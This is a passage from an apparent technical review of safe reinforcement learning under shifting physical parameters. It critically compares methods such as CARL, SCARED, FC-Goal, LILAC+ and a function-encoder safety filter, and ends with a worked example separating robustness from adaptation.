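Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary methods generalise better overall than the specialised ones, and that training on varied environments alone helps considerably. The result for RL² is weak evidence against adaptation itself, because RL² often failed to learn the task even with every parameter at its default. Its results therefore give little information about how much memory helps when the parameters change.

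The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the cart-pole, A2C scored 100 per cent for interpolation and 93.6 per cent for extrapolation. On the one-legged robot, PPO scored 85.5 per cent at the default values, 39.7 per cent for interpolation and 10.4 per cent for extrapolation.

In the hill-climbing task, the order was reversed. A2C scored 79.8 per cent at the default values, 84.1 for interpolation and 89.7 for extrapolation, even though Packer and colleagues had chosen the ranges by hand so that a learner trained on the default values would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. They suspected that many of the extreme settings were easy, since a light car with a strong engine gets up the hill in a few steps, and maps of the reward across the parameter ranges supported this. To find out whether unfamiliar values are harder, an experimenter needs a reference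 for the difficulty of each setting, such as the score of a learner trained on that setting alone.

The extrapolation score has two further weaknesses. First, two of its three components come from learners that trained on a single default setting, so it is weaker evidence than it appears about learners that trained on a range. Second, the extreme version puts every parameter outside its random interval at once. For the two-legged robot, the random intervals for power, density and friction are exactly the middle half of the full ranges. With three such parameters, the random and extreme versions each cover an eighth of the full space, as the table of shares shows. Neither version tests the remaining three quarters, where only one or two parameters are outside their random intervals. These cases probably matter most in practice, since a worn joint changes a robot's friction but not its density.

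In videos of the two-legged robot, Packer and colleagues also saw that learners trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took short, stiff steps, which made them slower but less likely to fall. They walked this way even with every parameter at its default value. Varied training gave them one cautious gait for all conditions, which is robustness in the sense used here.

### What the schedule tests

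The schedule matters as much as the ranges because it determines which earlier experience is still useful. Suppose the simulator draws a new pole length for each episode, independently and uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0 metres, and the learner starts each episode by guessing that length. Always guessing the middle of the range, 0.6 metres, gives an average error of 20 centimetres. Guessing the previous pole's length gives a larger average error, about 27 centimetres, because two independent draws differ on average by a third of the range.

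Over many episodes, a learner can find out how long the poles tend to be, how length affects the first swing, and which small push reveals the length at little risk. As in CASRL, this knowledge builds up in the weights across episodes, while the estimate of the current pole starts over in each one. Resampling the pole length every episode therefore tests whether the learner can infer it within that episode.

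If the same pole stays for many episodes and the learner may keep its interaction history, the test measures learning over repeated trials. The learner can make a mistake in the first episode and avoid it in the second. The average violation rate then depends on how long each pole stays, even if the learner makes the same number of violations with every new pole. Suppose a learner breaks a limit at 5 time steps while it works out the length of a new pole, and then stays safe until the pole changes. With 200 steps per episode, its violation rate is 2.5 per cent if the pole changes every episode and 0.05 per cent if each pole stays for 50 episodes.

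The third kind of schedule links each episode's values to earlier ones. If the pole grows by 2 centimetres per episode, the previous length is a good guess for the next one, and a learner that has learned the trend can predict it more accurately. Such a schedule can test anticipation, as long as the results include a comparison with a rule that assumes no change.

The zero-shot tests in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* score a single episode, so adaptation counts only if it happens within that episode. The survey gives two reasons to care about this case. First, a learner has to perform reasonably well from the start in the real world, even if it will keep learning, because otherwise it would be unsafe to deploy. Second, if inspectors have to verify a learner before its release, every later update to its weights could require another expensive inspection.

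### One task for dozens of episodes

The second reason also favours a learner that keeps its weights frozen and adapts only through its interaction history. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon et al., ICML 2026) presents such a method, SCARED. Unlike CASRL, SCARED keeps its history across episodes as long as the task stays the same.

In the simplest test, the learner moves around a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles, 25 in the example given. It can sense only its own position. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. Each episode lasts up to 30 steps, and the goal and obstacles stay in place for 50 episodes. The learner's network can take in 1,500 steps of history, exactly enough for 50 full-length episodes. The second test uses the same problem with a simulated wheeled or sliding robot,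 for 20 episodes of up to 75 steps. In the third, a simulated two-legged or four-legged robot is given different target speeds.

Moeini and colleagues state the aim as follows, where K is the number of episodes, G is the return of an episode, C is its cost and δ is the cost limit:

maximise E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K] subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every episode k

The limit is again on the average cost and applies from the first episode, so the learner gets no practice episodes exempt from it. At every step, SCARED also receives the unused part of the limit. With a limit of 5 and two obstacles already hit, it would receive 3.

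During pre-training, a penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the limit. Its weight rises while the worst episode is over the limit and falls when every episode is safely under it. Moeini and colleagues first considered a separate weight for each of the 50 episodes, but the weights for later episodes get fewer updates when a training run is short, which made learning unstable.

In the reported curves, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all the environments. With a higher cost limit, it explored more boldly and achieved a higher return. One comparison method, which imitates the learning histories of another safe algorithm, did fairly well on the grid, but with the four-legged robot its cost rose and its return fell over the episodes. Two meta-learning methods updated their weights during the test and still failed to learn safe behaviour. Moeini and colleagues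 attribute this to the methods' lack of a history that spans episodes, which is plausible for the grid, where a learner that forgets an obstacle will hit it again.

SCARED's weights can't change, so the rising curves show that it uses its history. They don't show that it can handle unfamiliar physics, because goals, obstacles and target speeds don't affect how a robot moves in response to an action. On the grid, SCARED has to remember a map, whereas a heavier robot would require it to relearn the effects of its actions.

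Moeini and colleagues designed their test layouts more carefully than most. Goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre of the map, where the learner starts, in pre-training and near the edges in testing. The probability of each square is proportional to exp(−αd) in training and exp(αd) in testing, where d is the distance from the centre. They prove that the overlap between the two distributions approaches zero as α tends to infinity, but they used α = 0.5, which leaves considerable overlap. If d is the ordinary distance, as in their description, the 37 squares nearest the centre receive about 70 per cent of the goals in training and about 23 per cent in testing. Their proof uses the squared distance, which would put more than 90 per cent of the test goals in the four corners. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on which formula the code follows. With either formula, every square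 can hold a goal in both phases, so the phases differ only in how often the learner meets each position. The target speeds are an easier test because they fall between those used in training, and Moeini and colleagues classify them as in-distribution.

Extra episodes with the same parameter values help only if the learner can use them. Packer and colleagues tested RL² with one, two and five episodes per set of values, scoring only the last episode. With A2C as the underlying method, average interpolation success fell from 65 per cent to 46 and then 41. They suggest that the longer histories made the network harder to train. On the swing-up task, however, success rose from 20 per cent to 58 and then 70. SCARED, which uses a newer type of network, did better with longer histories.

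### Values that depend on earlier ones

When conditions change during the learner's lifetime, old observations may mislead it, though they become useful again if the old conditions return. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, distinguish abrupt switches, gradual drift and conditions that recur. They argue that neither a good average return nor success on held-out tasks establishes that a learner can cope with these changes. They want studies to report how quickly performance recovers after each change and how much outdated evidence harms it.

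Two 2026 systems by Tomashevskiy add forecasting to safe driving. The tests use a simulated car that must merge onto a motorway. The context consists of conditions such as traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise.

In the first system, FC-Goal, the context stays fixed within an episode and persists to the next with a set probability. At 0.95, a context lasts 20 episodes on average, and at 0.50 it lasts two. FC-Goal infers the context from the start of an episode and forecasts at least ten episodes ahead. It puts a margin around each forecast based on the size of its past errors, then predicts a deliberately pessimistic clearance from other vehicles. A safety filter rejects any plan whose predicted clearance is too small.

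Tomashevskiy trained two standard learners, DQN and PPO, with and without this safety layer, using three random seeds. The table gives the collision rates.

| Chance that the context persists | DQN alone | DQN with FC-Goal | PPO alone | PPO with FC-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55% | 0.21% | 5.44% | 0.21% |
| 0.95 | 9.34% | 0.12% | 5.72% | 0.28% |
| 0.85 | 9.90% | 0.74% | 10.95% | 0.31% |
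| 0.70 | 18.83% | 0.20% | 16.21% | 0.21% |
| 0.50 | 19.12% | 0.95% | 16.56% | 0.20% |

The safety layer cut collisions by more than 90 per cent in every row, and the reward rose in eight of the ten comparisons. Tomashevskiy tuned the system at settings of 0.85 and above and treats 0.70 and 0.50 as out-of-training conditions. The context changes more often at those two settings, but the paper does not describe any new kinds of traffic there. A good score therefore shows that the system tolerates more frequent switches between contexts, but not whether it can cope with unfamiliar ones.

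The reported results do not show why collisions rose for DQN and PPO alone. For a fixed policy without memory of earlier episodes, the long-run collision rate depends on how often each context occurs, not on their order. So either the learners were still updating their weights, and were still adjusted to the previous context at each switch, or the mix of contexts differed between settings.

Tomashevskiy also tested the system with parts removed, at a persistence of 0.70. The collision rate, averaged over DQN and PPO, was 17.5 per cent with no safety layer, 6.7 with a fixed constraint and 2.7 with a constraint that depends on the current context. Adding forecasts lowered the rate by about a quarter, to 2.0, and adding a margin around the forecasts then cut that by about nine tenths, to 0.2.

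This pattern suggests that caution contributed more than forecasting. The schedule leaves little to forecast, because predicting no change is right at least 70 per cent of the time. The filter's formula also compares the clearance a given number of steps ahead with the context forecast for the same number of episodes ahead, although the context cannot change within an episode. As one result, the car prepares for a wider variety of traffic than it will meet. A schedule in which heavy traffic always followed light traffic would test forecasting better.

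The tests on other roads are a different kind of novelty, since they change the layout of the road as well as the traffic. Across the merging task and three held-out layouts, FC-Goal reduced collisions by between 87 and 97 per cent. (The row labelled "highway" matches the average of the merging results exactly, so two of the labels may be swapped.)

The second system, LILAC+, appears in Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*. It adjusts the safety constraints in three ways:

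- It tightens requirements such as the gap to the car in front when it detects or predicts more dangerous traffic.
- It compares the speed of the predicted change with the largest change that the safety layer has recently handled without an emergency fallback, and becomes more cautious if the predicted change is faster.
- It divides the remaining cost limit among the remaining steps.

The last two work together. If 4 units of the cost budget remain for 200 steps, the basic allowance is 0.02 units per step. If conditions are about to change one and a half times as fast as the learner can follow, the allowance might fall to about 0.013. Higher predicted risk lowers it further.

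Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained learner and with fixed constraints under strong changes, in 30 runs from 10 random seeds. The unconstrained learner averaged 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed constraints averaged 4.8 violations and a reward of 119, and LILAC+ averaged 1.6 violations and a reward of 110. Compared with fixed constraints, LILAC+ avoided two thirds of the violations for 8 per cent less reward. But fixed constraints alone achieved 98 per cent of LILAC+'s reduction in violations relative to the unconstrained learner.

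LILAC+ also reads the current context directly from the simulator, so the experiment tests how well the constraints respond to known conditions, not whether a learner can infer hidden ones. The predictor counts how often one context has followed another, with a bias towards no change. It can anticipate a switch that has occurred before but has no basis for predicting a new context, and Tomashevskiy lists shifts to new contexts among the system's limitations. The experiments included a condition with held-out shifts, but the results table covers only the strong changes and gives no separate figures for that condition.

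## How do learners fare outside the range they trained on?

Two experiments tested safe learners outside their training range. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) gave the learner one fixed target environment, such as one with a pole three times as long as any in training, and let it retrain there for ten episodes. Kwon and colleagues, whose shield adjusts to hidden parameters, froze the learner's weights before the test and drew new parameter values for every episode.

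### One new target and ten episodes to learn it

Zhang and colleagues named their method CARL, for cautious adaptation in reinforcement learning. During pre-training, the simulator draws a new parameter value for each episode, and an unsafe event, which they call a catastrophe, usually does not end the episode. During adaptation, the value stays fixed across episodes, and the first catastrophe ends the episode.

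| Task | What varies | Pre-training range | Test values | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | The pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves the rail |
| Car turning right at a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | The car touches the edge of the road |
| Robot hand rotating two balls | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | A ball drops |
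| Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner | Disabled joint | A random joint each time | The front foot, never disabled in training | The head touches the floor |

The farthest test value is 3.1 times the upper end of the training range for the pole, twice the upper end for the car, and 7 per cent above it for the balls. Measured in widths of the training range, however, the widest car and the largest ball are both two widths beyond the upper end. These distances therefore cannot be used to compare difficulty across tasks. No distance can be measured for the half-cheetah, because it never trained with that joint disabled.

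Car width also changes the safety limit. A position that is safe for a narrow car puts a wide one on the edge of the road. The learner observes its position, speed and steering angle, but not its width. It has to find out which states are safe, whereas Chen and colleagues assumed that the learner knows this.

### Two kinds of caution

CARL builds on PETS, the planner of Chua and colleagues that trains several networks to predict the next state. (For the hand, Zhang and colleagues used a stronger planner, because PETS could not learn the task.) PETS samples N possible futures for an action sequence A and averages their rewards:

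R(A) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

CARL keeps this score during pre-training and switches to a cautious one for the adaptation phase. Zhang and colleagues tested two cautious scores. The version they call CARL (Reward) counts only the worst futures:

R_γ(A) = (sum of the lowest 100 − γ per cent of the rewards) / N

They set γ to 50, which keeps the worse half. Dividing by N makes the score half the average of the worse half, but this affects all plans equally. Like CASRL's conditional value at risk, the score favours a plan with reliably moderate outcomes over one with a higher average but some very bad ones. It needs no safety information beyond the reward, so it avoids danger only where the model predicts that danger will reduce reward.

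CARL (State) penalises predicted catastrophes directly:

R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ × g(A)

To compute g(A), the planner finds, for each step of the plan, the share of networks that give a catastrophe a probability above β, and adds up the shares. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and λ to 10,000 times the number of networks. With five networks, the score therefore drops by 10,000 each time one network's estimate for one step exceeds β, far more than the reward a plan can collect. In effect, the planner looks for the plan with the fewest such estimates and uses the reward to choose among plans that tie. If every plan ends in a catastrophe, it will tend to pick one that postpones it, because fewer of the planned steps then come after the catastrophe. This version requires someone to label the catastrophic states during pre-training.

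As data from the target come in, CARL retrains its networks on them together with the old pre-training data, which keeps the retraining stable.

The equation for a lightweight pole shows how far outside the training range this caution can help. At a tilt of 0.1 radians on a cart at constant speed, poles of 0.8 to 0.4 metres tip with angular accelerations of 1.2 to 2.5 radians per second squared. The networks aren't given the pole's length, so they can learn from pre-training only that the outcome lies somewhere in this range. A 1-metre pole accelerates at 0.98, just below the range, and a 2.5-metre pole at 0.39, less than a third of the range's minimum. A planner that guards against the whole range is therefore nearly prepared for the 1-metre pole but badly prepared for the 2.5-metre one. The networks may disagree more on unfamiliar data, which would widen the range of predictions, but the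 wider range might still not include the true value.

### Comparisons with unequal training

The most informative comparison is with MB + Finetune, which has the same pre-training as CARL and also retrains on the target, but keeps the ordinary average as its score. Any difference between the two must therefore come from CARL's caution.

The other comparison methods learn a policy directly and need more data, so Zhang and colleagues gave them more pre-training episodes than CARL. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against an opponent that pushes the pole or the runner's body, received 2 times as many in one version and 20 times as many in another. A policy trained with MAML, which searches for weights that need only a small correction, received 1,500 times as many. CARL pre-trained on the cart-pole for about 50 episodes, so the others had roughly 100, 1,000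 and 75,000 on that task. Greater experience therefore can't explain CARL's lead, but differences in how the methods learn and whether they plan could. Neither RARL nor MAML learned the hand task, and MAML also failed on the car.

Zhang and colleagues scored each learner by its highest reward in any of ten adaptation episodes, averaged over 10 random seeds. For the hand, they used 15 rounds of 35 attempts. Failures cannot lower this score once a learner has succeeded, so a car that makes the turn once and crashes nine times scores as well as one that makes the turn ten times. They therefore also counted catastrophes, although each episode can add at most one to the count.

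### Caution costs a little nearby and helps far away

Inside the training range, CARL (State) did slightly worse than the best methods on the cart-pole and the car. MB + Finetune earned high rewards there with few catastrophes, so a more cautious method had little to prevent. As the poles grew longer and the cars wider, CARL did better than the other methods. MB + Finetune's rewards fell steeply on poles outside the range, and its cars hit the edge of the road more often with each increase in width. RARL with 20 times the training stayed competitive with CARL for longer but fell behind at the values farthest from the training range.

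On poles of length 1.5 and above, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL still earned more reward because its catastrophes came later. At length 2.5, both versions of CARL had higher returns in the first episode and reached best returns above 70, while the other methods hardly improved in ten episodes. A later fall gives the learner more data to retrain on, but it helps little if a single fall would destroy the machine.

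The car experiment gives stronger evidence. When the car was 0.2 wide, twice the widest in training, only CARL (State) completed the turn. It touched the edge of the road much less often than the other methods, which did so in nearly every episode, and its rate kept falling as it retrained.

On the half-cheetah with the disabled front foot, CARL (State), MB + Finetune and RARL with 20 times the training began with similar rewards. CARL (State) pulled ahead about halfway through the ten episodes and reached around 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the other two. It also had the fewest catastrophes, while RARL had one in every episode. On the longest pole, the widest car and the largest balls, CARL (State) instead led from the first episode, when it had little or no data from the target environment, so its caution helped before any adaptation had taken place.

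Caution about reward alone was much less reliable. On the half-cheetah, CARL (Reward) reached only about 750, well below MB + Finetune, which uses no caution. A plausible reason is that a plan's worst outcomes can be poor because the runner is slow, so avoiding them does not necessarily prevent falls. In the hand task, CARL (Reward) dropped the balls more often than MB + Finetune at every size, which is harder to explain because dropping a ball loses a large amount of reward. CARL (State) dropped them less often than MB + Finetune at every size and earned more reward at five of the six.

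To compare the ordinary and cautious planners, Zhang and colleagues started both from the same moment with identical network weights. The cautious car drove more slowly and took a wider turn, in some runs backing up before completing it, while the ordinary car clipped the corner. With a pole of length 1.0, the cautious planner kept the pole closer to upright but used much more of the rail, which raised the risk of running off the end. This fits the geometry of the task, since the cart must travel at least L × θ to get under the tip of a pole of length L tilted by θ radians. For a 2.5-metre pole tilted by 0.1 radians, that is 25 centimetres, against 8 for the longest pole in training. On a short enough rail, it becomes very hard to avoid both dropping the pole and running off the end.

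More caution did not always mean fewer catastrophes. With β at 0.25, where a network needs less certainty to issue a warning, the car often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other road edges that it had not encountered in training. With β at 0.75, the car and the cart-pole did best inside the training range, but the car had the most collisions outside it. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how far the target is from training, and the learner does not have this information when it starts.

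### Frozen weights and a quick estimate

In the test by Kwon and colleagues, the physics changes with every episode and the weights stay fixed, so the learner cannot retrain and has to estimate the new physics from the current episode. They published the method in 2025 and revised it in January 2026, with different parameters and ranges.

The estimate comes from a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

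predicted next state = b₁ × g₁(s, a) + b₂ × g₂(s, a) + … + b_k × g_k(s, a)

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks that take the current state s and action a. Kwon and colleagues train them on 1,000 simulated episodes with varied physics and then freeze them. During an episode, only the coefficients b₁ to b_k change. The encoder calculates them by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the squared prediction errors on the transitions recorded so far. This takes little computing time because it inverts only a k × k matrix. The policy receives the coefficients as inputs along with the state.

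The light pole is a convenient example, because a single function is enough. Its equation can be written as

angular acceleration = (1/L) × (g × θ − the cart's acceleration)

The bracket serves as g₁, and the coefficient b₁ is 1/L. In training, poles of 0.4 to 0.8 metres give coefficients between 1.25 and 2.5. With a 2.5-metre pole at a tilt of 0.1 radians and constant speed, the bracket is 0.98 and the measured acceleration is 0.39, so least squares gives a coefficient of 0.4. The prediction is correct even though that value never occurred in training. There is no comparable reason to expect a network that infers a hidden description from the history, as CASRL's does, to produce the right value outside its training range.

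The encoder learns its functions from data, and these need not match the true equations. For the navigation robots, Kwon and colleagues used three functions to represent physics with more than three hidden parameters. Encoders with 6, 9 or 12 functions learned in fewer passes through the data but ended up about as accurate.

### The penalty and the filter

Two further parts deal with safety. The first is a penalty during training, which Kwon and colleagues call the safety-regularised objective. For each action a in state s, it compares the cost that the learner expects after that action, Q_C, with the cost that it expects from the state on average, V_C:

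penalty(a) = π(a | s) × Q_C(s, a) / (V_C(s) + ε)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training maximises the expected reward minus α times this penalty. The revised version averages the expected cost over actions close to a. Because of the division, the size of the penalty does not depend on how large costs typically are in a task. If the policy never incurs a cost, the penalty is zero for every action and training maximises only the expected reward.

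If the policy chooses equally often between two pushes with expected costs of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the penalties are 0.25 and 0.75, with the larger one for the dangerous push. If it picks the dangerous push only 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 1.2, and the penalties become 0.75 for the safe push and 0.25 for the dangerous one. Kwon and colleagues penalise rare actions less to encourage exploration, but this means that the safer action can get the larger penalty. In their trials with one base method, a higher α reduced violations for the simpler of two robots in most tasks but had no consistent effect for the other.

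The second part is the safety filter, which runs at every time step:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
2. Otherwise, the filter draws several candidate actions from the policy, for example 10.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The filter computes a safety score, which is the predicted clearance from the nearest hazard minus twice the margin Γ.
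5. It picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score. If no candidate has one, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which sets Γ from recent prediction errors so that new errors should rarely exceed it (2 per cent of the time in the 2025 version). If the predicted clearance is 0.12 and Γ is 0.04, the score is 0.04 and the action passes. If the predictions get worse and Γ rises to 0.07, the score drops to −0.02 and the same action fails. The filter therefore becomes more cautious in unfamiliar physics without being told to by the designer. A theorem on the average cost rate depends on this margin.

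The filter has three limitations. It looks only one step ahead, so a robot with a lot of momentum can reach a position where every candidate action leads to a collision. Kwon and colleagues rely on the training penalty to keep the robot away from such positions. The candidates also come from the policy, so the filter cannot choose a safe action that the policy would almost never propose. Finally, for the first 100 steps of an episode, the filter runs without the margin while it collects the errors needed to calibrate it. The learner knows least about the new physics during these steps, but the published violation rates are averages over the whole episode and do not show how many violations occurred in them.

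### Five parameters, all out of range

The main tests use two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a wheeled one called Car. Each drives to a goal, presses a button, pushes an object to a target, or circles inside a boundary, and every task has hazards to avoid or limits to stay within. In the revised version, the simulator multiplies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by separate random factors at the start of every episode. Each factor lies between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, and either between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 in the test.

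The low interval covers only 0.15 of the combined length of 0.95, so a uniform draw over both intervals would make a factor low 16 per cent of the time. Kwon and colleagues avoid this imbalance by first choosing one of the intervals with equal probability, so half of the draws are low. The exception is damping in the circling task, which is always high because the simulator becomes unstable when damping is low.

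With five independent factors, all five are low in one episode out of 32 and all five are high in another. The remaining 94 per cent mix low and high values. No episode has just one or two parameters out of range, and the extreme version of Packer and colleagues' tests had the same gap.

The new physics was not the only change. In the goal, button and push tasks, Kwon and colleagues also added two hazards. More hazards would probably cause more violations even with familiar physics, so a rise in violations from training to test cannot be put down to the parameters. The comparison between methods is still fair, since all of them faced the same hazards. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have to run the new physics with the old layout and the old physics with the new one. In the revised version, the circling task keeps its layout, which makes it the only one of the four that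 isolates the change in physics. (The 2025 version had narrowed its safe region.)

Another experiment, with the half-cheetah, is cleaner. It scales 14 parameters, including friction, body segment lengths and joint gear ratios. The scaling factors run from 0.7 to 1.3 in training and from 0.4 to 0.7 or 1.3 to 1.6 in the test. The half-cheetah has to stay below the same speed limit in both phases.

### What the filter achieved

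In the 2025 version, Kwon and colleagues trained each method for 2 million steps with 3 random seeds, tested each trained policy for 100 episodes, and plotted return against violation rate outside the training range. In every task, the penalty and filter together produced results in or near the region with high return and few violations, and each part did less well on its own. Two standard methods that raise a penalty when costs exceed the limit earned high returns but had many violations. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts every update to the policy, had few violations but often failed to learn the task.

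The revised version gives exact violation rates only for the training range. These were measured at the end of training for two base methods, RCPO and PPO-Lag. Both methods received the true parameter values when run alone, but used the function encoder's estimate when combined with the penalty and the filter. The figures below are for 10 candidate actions and α = 1.

| Robot and task | RCPO, told the values | RCPO with penalty and filter | PPO-Lag, told the values | PPO-Lag with penalty and filter |
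|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 2.29% | 3.35% | 2.86% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.98% | 2.94% | 2.87% |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.65% | 1.15% | 0.92% |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 2.16% | 13.38% | 2.42% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84% | 3.36% | 3.79% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.92% | 3.58% | 3.35% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.86% | 1.14% | 1.12% |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.44% | 2.57% | 1.01% |

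The additions lowered the violation rate in seven of eight cases with PPO-Lag, but with RCPO they lowered it in four and raised it in four. Most of the differences are small for an experiment with three seeds. The large exception is the Point robot in the circling task with PPO-Lag, where the violation rate fell from 13.4 to 2.4 per cent and the return fell from 30.9 to 27.3. In the push task, returns stayed close to zero for every method, so the low violation rates there may only mean that the robots did little.

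Changing the number of candidate actions between 5 and 50 had no consistent effect on safety. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to prediction errors. A large error widens the margin, and the filter may then rank the candidates wrongly. If so, improving the predictions would help more than adding candidates.

The filter added little running time. In the 2025 version, episodes took 3 to 14 per cent longer than with an ordinary safe learner in seven of the eight combinations of robot and task, and 9 per cent less time in the eighth. The full check ran at 6 to 23 per cent of time steps. This rate measures how often the robot was close to a hazard, not how often the policy's own choice would have been unsafe. For the Point robot in the circling task, the rate was 5.9 per cent with a spread of 5.2 between runs, so three seeds give only a rough estimate.

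### Telling a learner the truth may not help it

A comparison learner that receives the true parameter values is an oracle. Its performance may not be an upper bound, even though having the values should be at least as useful as estimating them. In some of the tasks Kwon and colleagues tested, policies with the function encoder's estimate outperformed policies with the true values. Variation also remained hard to handle when the true values were available. When Kwon and colleagues trained six safe learning methods with the Point robot and gave them the values, the total return over training was 25.87 with fixed parameters and 16.49 with varying ones. The total cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41.

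An oracle policy, which receives the true environment parameters as input, is not a reliable upper bound on performance outside the training range. Suppose its gravity input was always between 0.3 and 1.7 in training, and the test sets it to 2.5. The input is correct, but the network was never trained on such values, so its output depends on how its weights happen to extrapolate. The robot may then do worse than one whose policy has no gravity input. Beating the oracle in this test therefore shows less than beating a true upper bound would.

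The function encoder's policy has the same weakness. In the pole example, the encoder correctly finds a coefficient of 0.4 for the long pole, but a policy trained on coefficients from 1.25 to 2.5 has no experience with 0.4. The filter has an advantage because it uses the coefficient to make a prediction and does not need a learned response to it.

Kwon and colleagues also tested predictions separately, training several models on 1,000 episodes from the training range and measuring their errors on 200 episodes from outside it. The function encoder was about as accurate as two models that received the true values, and it gave better safety and higher returns than a transformer, a network that reads the history as a sequence. This is good evidence that the predictions lost little accuracy when the physics was estimated rather than known. It is weaker evidence that they were accurate enough for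 safe driving, since the inputs were also unfamiliar to the two models that received the true values. A learner trained on the test range would be a better reference for both the predictions and the policies.

### How far is far?

The two experiments test at different distances from the training range. Zhang and colleagues tested poles at 1.25, 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 times the longest training length, and failure in every episode became typical somewhere between 1.25 and 1.9 times. In the main test of Kwon and colleagues, the highest factor is about 1.5 times the top of the training range and the lowest is half the bottom, but most draws are closer to the range. Their good results therefore come from distances where CARL's cart-pole may also have been manageable. They drew all test values from the same two intervals and did not report results by distance, so their experiment does not show where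 the shield would begin to fail.

When several parameters change, the distance between their test and training values may also not match how unfamiliar the test is to the learner. For example, how quickly a coasting robot slows depends on its damping divided by its mass. In training, this ratio ranges from 0.18 to 5.7 times its default. If damping and mass are both low or both high in the test, the ratio is between 0.5 and 2 times its default. The robot then coasts as it did in training, although it responds to its motors in an unfamiliar way because its mass is new. If one is low and the other high, the ratio is always outside the training range, and can be as small as 0.06 or as large as 17 times its default. Wherever damping can take both low and high values, each case makes up half of the episodes, so an average over all of them could hide excellent results in one half and poor results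 in the other.

For the cautious planner, the effect of caution depended on how far the test was from the training range, so a test at one distance would have shown only one of three effects. Inside the range, caution slightly lowered the reward. Outside it, caution let the widest car complete its turn, but with the longest poles it only delayed the fall.

Guan and colleagues (2024) developed COSTA, a method for offline safe meta-reinforcement learning. "Offline" means that it pre-trains on data recorded earlier on a variety of tasks, without new trials. When COSTA adapts to a new task online, it tries to stay within the kind of behaviour that its data cover. This precaution is sensible when the data include something similar to the new task, but it helps little with a pole three times as long as any in the recordings.

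## Do the scores show robustness or adaptation?

A good score under changing parameters may come from robustness alone, because one cautious rule may work for every value in the test. To find out whether a learner adapts, an experimenter needs to compare its score with those of the best policy that never adapts and a policy that knows the parameters from the start.

### A car on an unknown road

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 10 metres. On a road with friction coefficient μ, its highest safe speed is

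v = √(2 × μ × g × 10)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At the start of each episode, the simulator sets μ to 0.2 (snow) or 0.8 (dry tarmac) with equal probability. The safe speeds are 6.3 metres per second on snow and 12.5 on a dry road. The return is the average speed, and the car violates the constraint at every time step at which it is going too fast to stop in 10 metres.

A fixed policy, which reads only the current state, has to drive at 6.3 on both roads to be safe. An oracle knows the friction and always drives at the right speed. An adaptive learner drives at 6.3 for the first fifth of each episode while it tests the brakes to identify the road, then drives at the safe speed for that road.

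| Policy | Speed on snow | Average speed on dry road | Average over both | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0% |
| Adaptive | 6.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 0% |
| Oracle | 6.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 0% |

Two gaps describe the adaptive learner:

adaptation gain = adaptive return − best fixed policy's return = 8.8 − 6.3 = 2.5

cost of not knowing = oracle return − adaptive return = 9.4 − 8.8 = 0.6

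All three policies have zero violations, so reporting only safety would show no difference between them. The adaptive learner's speed alone doesn't show adaptation either, because a fixed policy would score about the same if the most slippery road in the test had a friction of 0.4.

The adaptation gain and the learner's shortfall from the oracle depend on the test as well as on the learner. They add up to 3.1, the oracle's lead over the fixed policy, which is the most that adaptation could gain. If the test used frictions of 0.5 and 0.6, that lead would be only 0.5, so even an excellent learner could gain little. Episode length also matters, because a 20-second brake test takes up a fifth of a 100-second episode but four fifths of a 25-second one. In the shorter episode, the adaptation gain falls to 0.6 and the shortfall rises to 2.5, although the learner measures friction just as well.

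When the friction is 0.1, as on ice, the safe speed is 4.4. The fixed policy still drives at 6.3, needs 20 metres to stop, and violates the constraint at every time step. The adaptive learner also drives at 6.3 for the first fifth of the episode, so it is unsafe during that time. If it has learned to measure friction and work out a safe speed, it then slows to 4.4 and finishes with a violation rate of 20 per cent. If it has only learned to tell snow from dry tarmac, it treats ice as snow and does no better than the fixed policy.

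On ice, the fixed policy has the highest return at 6.3, followed by the learner that measures friction at 4.8 and the oracle at 4.4. Both gaps are negative because the faster policies gain their speed by breaking the limit. Gaps in return are therefore meaningful only between policies that meet the same limit. For other policies, the experimenter can calculate the gaps in violation rate instead. Here adaptation lowers the violation rate by 80 percentage points, and not knowing the friction in advance raises it by 20.

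### Better scores without adaptation

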